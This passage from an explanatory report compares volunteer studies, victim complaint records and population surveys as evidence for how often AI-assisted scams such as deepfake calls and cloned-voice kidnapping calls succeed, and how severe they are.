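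In other cases the results seem to conflict because they measure different things. Gallup found no difference by age in how often people fell victim to scams. But the average loss per complaint to the FBI was about $38,500 for people aged 60 and over and $5,000 for people in their twenties. Age may therefore affect how much victims lose more than how often people are scammed. A study that compared click rates among younger and older volunteers could find no difference and miss a large gap in the money at risk.

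A volunteer study can also end before an attack would have succeeded. In 2024, a finance worker at a multinational firm in Hong Kong suspected that a message was phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, and paid out about $25.6 million. A test that ended when the worker became suspicious might have recorded a failed attack.

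Volunteer studies are better at showing whether AI made a difference, because researchers can randomly assign people to an AI or a human. Nobody can replay Del Mastro's morning with an actor in place of a cloned voice, and the FBI doesn't know how many of the people who mentioned AI would have lost money anyway. Victims' records are better at showing what happens after an attack succeeds. In terms of the four factors in expected harm, each kind of evidence is strongest where the other is weakest:

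| Factor | Volunteer studies | Victims' records |
|---|---|---|
| Target is reached | The researchers know how many messages they sent, but choose the targets and sometimes bypass filters | Nobody knows how many attempts there were, because most leave no complaint |
| Target acts | Counted, but among people who agreed to a study | Mostly people who acted, with few of those who ignored the attack |
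| Action leads to a loss | Researchers prevent the loss | Losses are overrepresented, and those that a bank or friend prevented are often missing |
| Severity | Mild or brief effects only | Serious and lasting effects, mainly among people who chose to report them |

Complaint counts alone can't show how often a scam succeeds, because they don't include the number of people scammers reached. If 400 people complain in one year about cloned-voice kidnapping calls, and one victim in ten complains, there were 4,000 victims. The success rate would be 0.1 percent if scammers reached 4 million people, but 10 percent if they reached 40,000. A volunteer study can't measure this rate either, because no ethics board would let researchers make people believe that their children were about to die. A study with a milder story would measure the success rate of a different scam.

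A survey of the general population gives a better estimate of how common a harm is, because it also reaches people who were never harmed. Gallup's estimate of 15 million victims means that roughly one American adult in 18 lost money to a scam in 2025. But that figure combines people who lost $50 with people who lost their savings, and rarer harms are much harder to measure this way. If one person in 10,000 suffered serious harm from an AI system each year, a survey of 10,000 people would find one case on average and would have about a 37 percent chance of finding none. Finding 100 cases would take a survey of about a million people. Even that survey would include only people willing to answer it, and might miss those whom the harm had left most ill or isolated.
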